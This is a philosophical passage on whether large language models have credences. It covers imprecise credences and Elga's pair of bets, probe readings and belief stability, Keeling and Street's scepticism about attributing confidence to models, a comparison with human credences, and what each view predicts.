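Imprecise credences can lead to odd choices, as the philosopher Adam Elga showed with a pair of bets. Applied to Surat, the first bet is one where the agent loses $10 if the city is in India and wins $15 if it is not. In the second, the agent wins $15 if Surat is in India and loses $10 if it is not. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But the first bet has an expected loss of $5 at a credence of 0.80, and the second has an expected loss of $1.25 at a credence of 0.35. If an agent may refuse any bet that has an expected loss under some function in its set, it may refuse both and give up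 the certain $5. An agent with a precise credence who values only expected money would always accept at least one of them.

Defenders of imprecise credences can answer that an agent who knows both bets are coming should consider them together. Taking both has a higher expected value than refusing both under every credence function in the set. This answer doesn't help an agent who learns of the second bet only after refusing the first, unless the agent takes that refusal into account.

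Another difficulty with language models is deciding which probabilities belong in the set. The experimenter could include every probability given by a near-best probe, but adding one more probe might widen the range from 0.35–0.80 to 0.20–0.80 without any change in the model. The spread may therefore reflect only how little the experimenter knows. To show that the imprecision is in the model, the experimenter would have to link the width of the range to something the model does.

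Dies and colleagues found that a single probability leaves out information that helps predict a model's behaviour. A belief's probability explained less than half the variation in its stability (median 46% for cities, 39% for medicines and 47% for word meanings). When they repeatedly challenged models in conversation about beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable beliefs moved more on average in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject.

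Low stability is only weak evidence that a model's credence is imprecise, in the sense that the model has a set of probability functions rather than one. The measure of stability uses conditional probabilities, and a single precise probability function over many statements contains those too. Under such a function, two statements can both have a probability of 0.80 and still respond differently to new information, so the results are a reason to look beyond the credence in a single statement.

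### No credence to read

All these views attribute some kind of credence to the model, even if it is indeterminate or imprecise. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask whether models have credences at all. They first argue that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. Many researchers want models to be honest about their own confidence, not just to produce useful numbers. Calibration isn't enough for that, because a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. If models have no credences, these literal claims are false.

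Keeling and Street consider it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. They accept that probes can predict truth from activations, and that this makes it more plausible that models have attitudes to statements. But those attitudes might not be beliefs. If a model happened to have stronger desires for true statements than for false ones, a probe could predict truth from those desires. Even a belief-like state might only sort statements into true and false, without any degree of confidence.

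They are also sceptical of credences inferred from a model's answers. One reason is temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. A model assigns each possible next token a score, divides the scores by the temperature, and turns the results into probabilities. If "yes" scores 1 higher than "no" and these are the only options, the probability of "yes" depends on the temperature as follows.

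| Temperature | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.62 |

The user chooses the temperature, so it can't be part of the model's credence. Keeling and Street accept that a temperature of 1 is a natural choice, because training typically uses that value. But they say researchers still need a reason to think the resulting probability reflects a credence.

They also reject formulas that count only assent and dissent, like that of Hofweber and colleagues, because answers like "probably" also express an attitude to the statement. If "yes" has a probability of 70% and "probably" has 12%, there is no obvious way to combine the two, because "probably" already expresses a degree of confidence. Hofweber and colleagues leave out such answers deliberately, so the objection is about whether their definition captures a credence.

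Some sceptics go further and argue that a system trained to predict the next word can't have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that keeping track of the truth may help a model predict text, so the training objective doesn't rule out beliefs. Whether a particular model has beliefs is largely an empirical question.

The evidence has improved since Keeling and Street wrote. Kumaran and colleagues changed how often a model abstained by steering it, and Smolin and Wilder inferred beliefs that predicted decisions in new settings. These results suggest that something in capable models functions partly as a credence. They may not satisfy Keeling and Street, who are asking about the kind of mental state that people have. A number fitted to behaviour need not correspond to any state that causes it, and a steering vector can affect a decision without representing a degree of belief.

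Chalmers offers a way to avoid part of this dispute by extending the idea of an attitude to systems that may not have minds. A thermostat, for instance, represents the current temperature and has a target temperature, though few people would say it has beliefs and desires. A language model could have a credence in this sense without having a mind. But the broader definition doesn't make the credence more precise, so an experimenter would still have to find out whether the model's state corresponds to 0.80, to a range or only to a place in a ranking.

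### Do people have exact credences?

People's stated probabilities also change with the question. When the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked people how likely it was that a death was due to natural causes, the answers were lower than the total people gave for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes listed separately. If such results don't show that people lack credences, similar results can't show that language models lack them. Smolin and Wilder similarly say that people turn vague beliefs into exact numbers imperfectly, and that how they are asked can affect the number.

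Some of these changes may be reasonable. Levinstein and Herrmann cite economists who questioned the standard account of framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same options are described in different words. Participants in the experiments may have learned something from what the experimenter chose to mention. A language model could likewise use the words around a statement as information about what the user wants to know.

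The comparison has limits, because we have more evidence about what people believe. If someone keeps buying shares in a company, we can infer that they expect the price to rise, whatever they say. A model that only holds conversations gives us little evidence beyond its words, although one that uses tools or carries out long tasks gives us more. People's beliefs also seem more stable. One line of instructions would not convince most people that they were someone else, but it may have been enough to change Gemini's belief about which model it was.

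The comparison with people therefore answers one objection to the view that language models have credences, but gives little reason to accept that view. If anything, it casts more doubt on the idea that people have exact credences. Probably no fact about me makes my credence in rain tomorrow 0.62 instead of 0.63. Realism about human credences can still be true, because explaining why I take an umbrella requires only a rough degree of belief. A realist about models' credences could likewise ignore the difference between 0.80 and 0.78, but would still have to explain the difference between 0.80 and 0.35.

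### What each view predicts

The views differ most clearly on how the readings should change as probes improve and how the readings should relate to the model's choices.

| View | Expected pattern of readings |
|---|---|
| One credence | Readings move towards the same value as experimenters correct known faults, such as sensitivity to irrelevant attributes. |
| Several states | Readings form groups by layer or context. Better probes reduce the differences within each group but not between groups, and each group predicts different behaviour. |
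| Best interpretation | Readings that fit the model's behaviour agree roughly. The differences that remain make no difference to any prediction about what the model will do. |
| Imprecise credence | Readings settle into a stable range, which is narrow for familiar facts and wider where the model has learned little. The model tends to avoid bets on either side when the odds fall within the range. |
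| No credence | Readings continue to depend on the training labels, the probe family and its settings. No readout predicts the model's choices well across different tasks. |

A wide spread among today's probes is compatible with every row, because some of the spread may come from faults that experimenters have not yet corrected. Two groups of readings would not prove that a model has two credences, since one group could reflect the answer the model is about to give.

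Accurate probes can agree because they all match the same truth labels, whether or not the model has a single credence. Their agreement on statements the model is mistaken or unsure about is better evidence of a single credence, because the model's credence should differ from the labels there.
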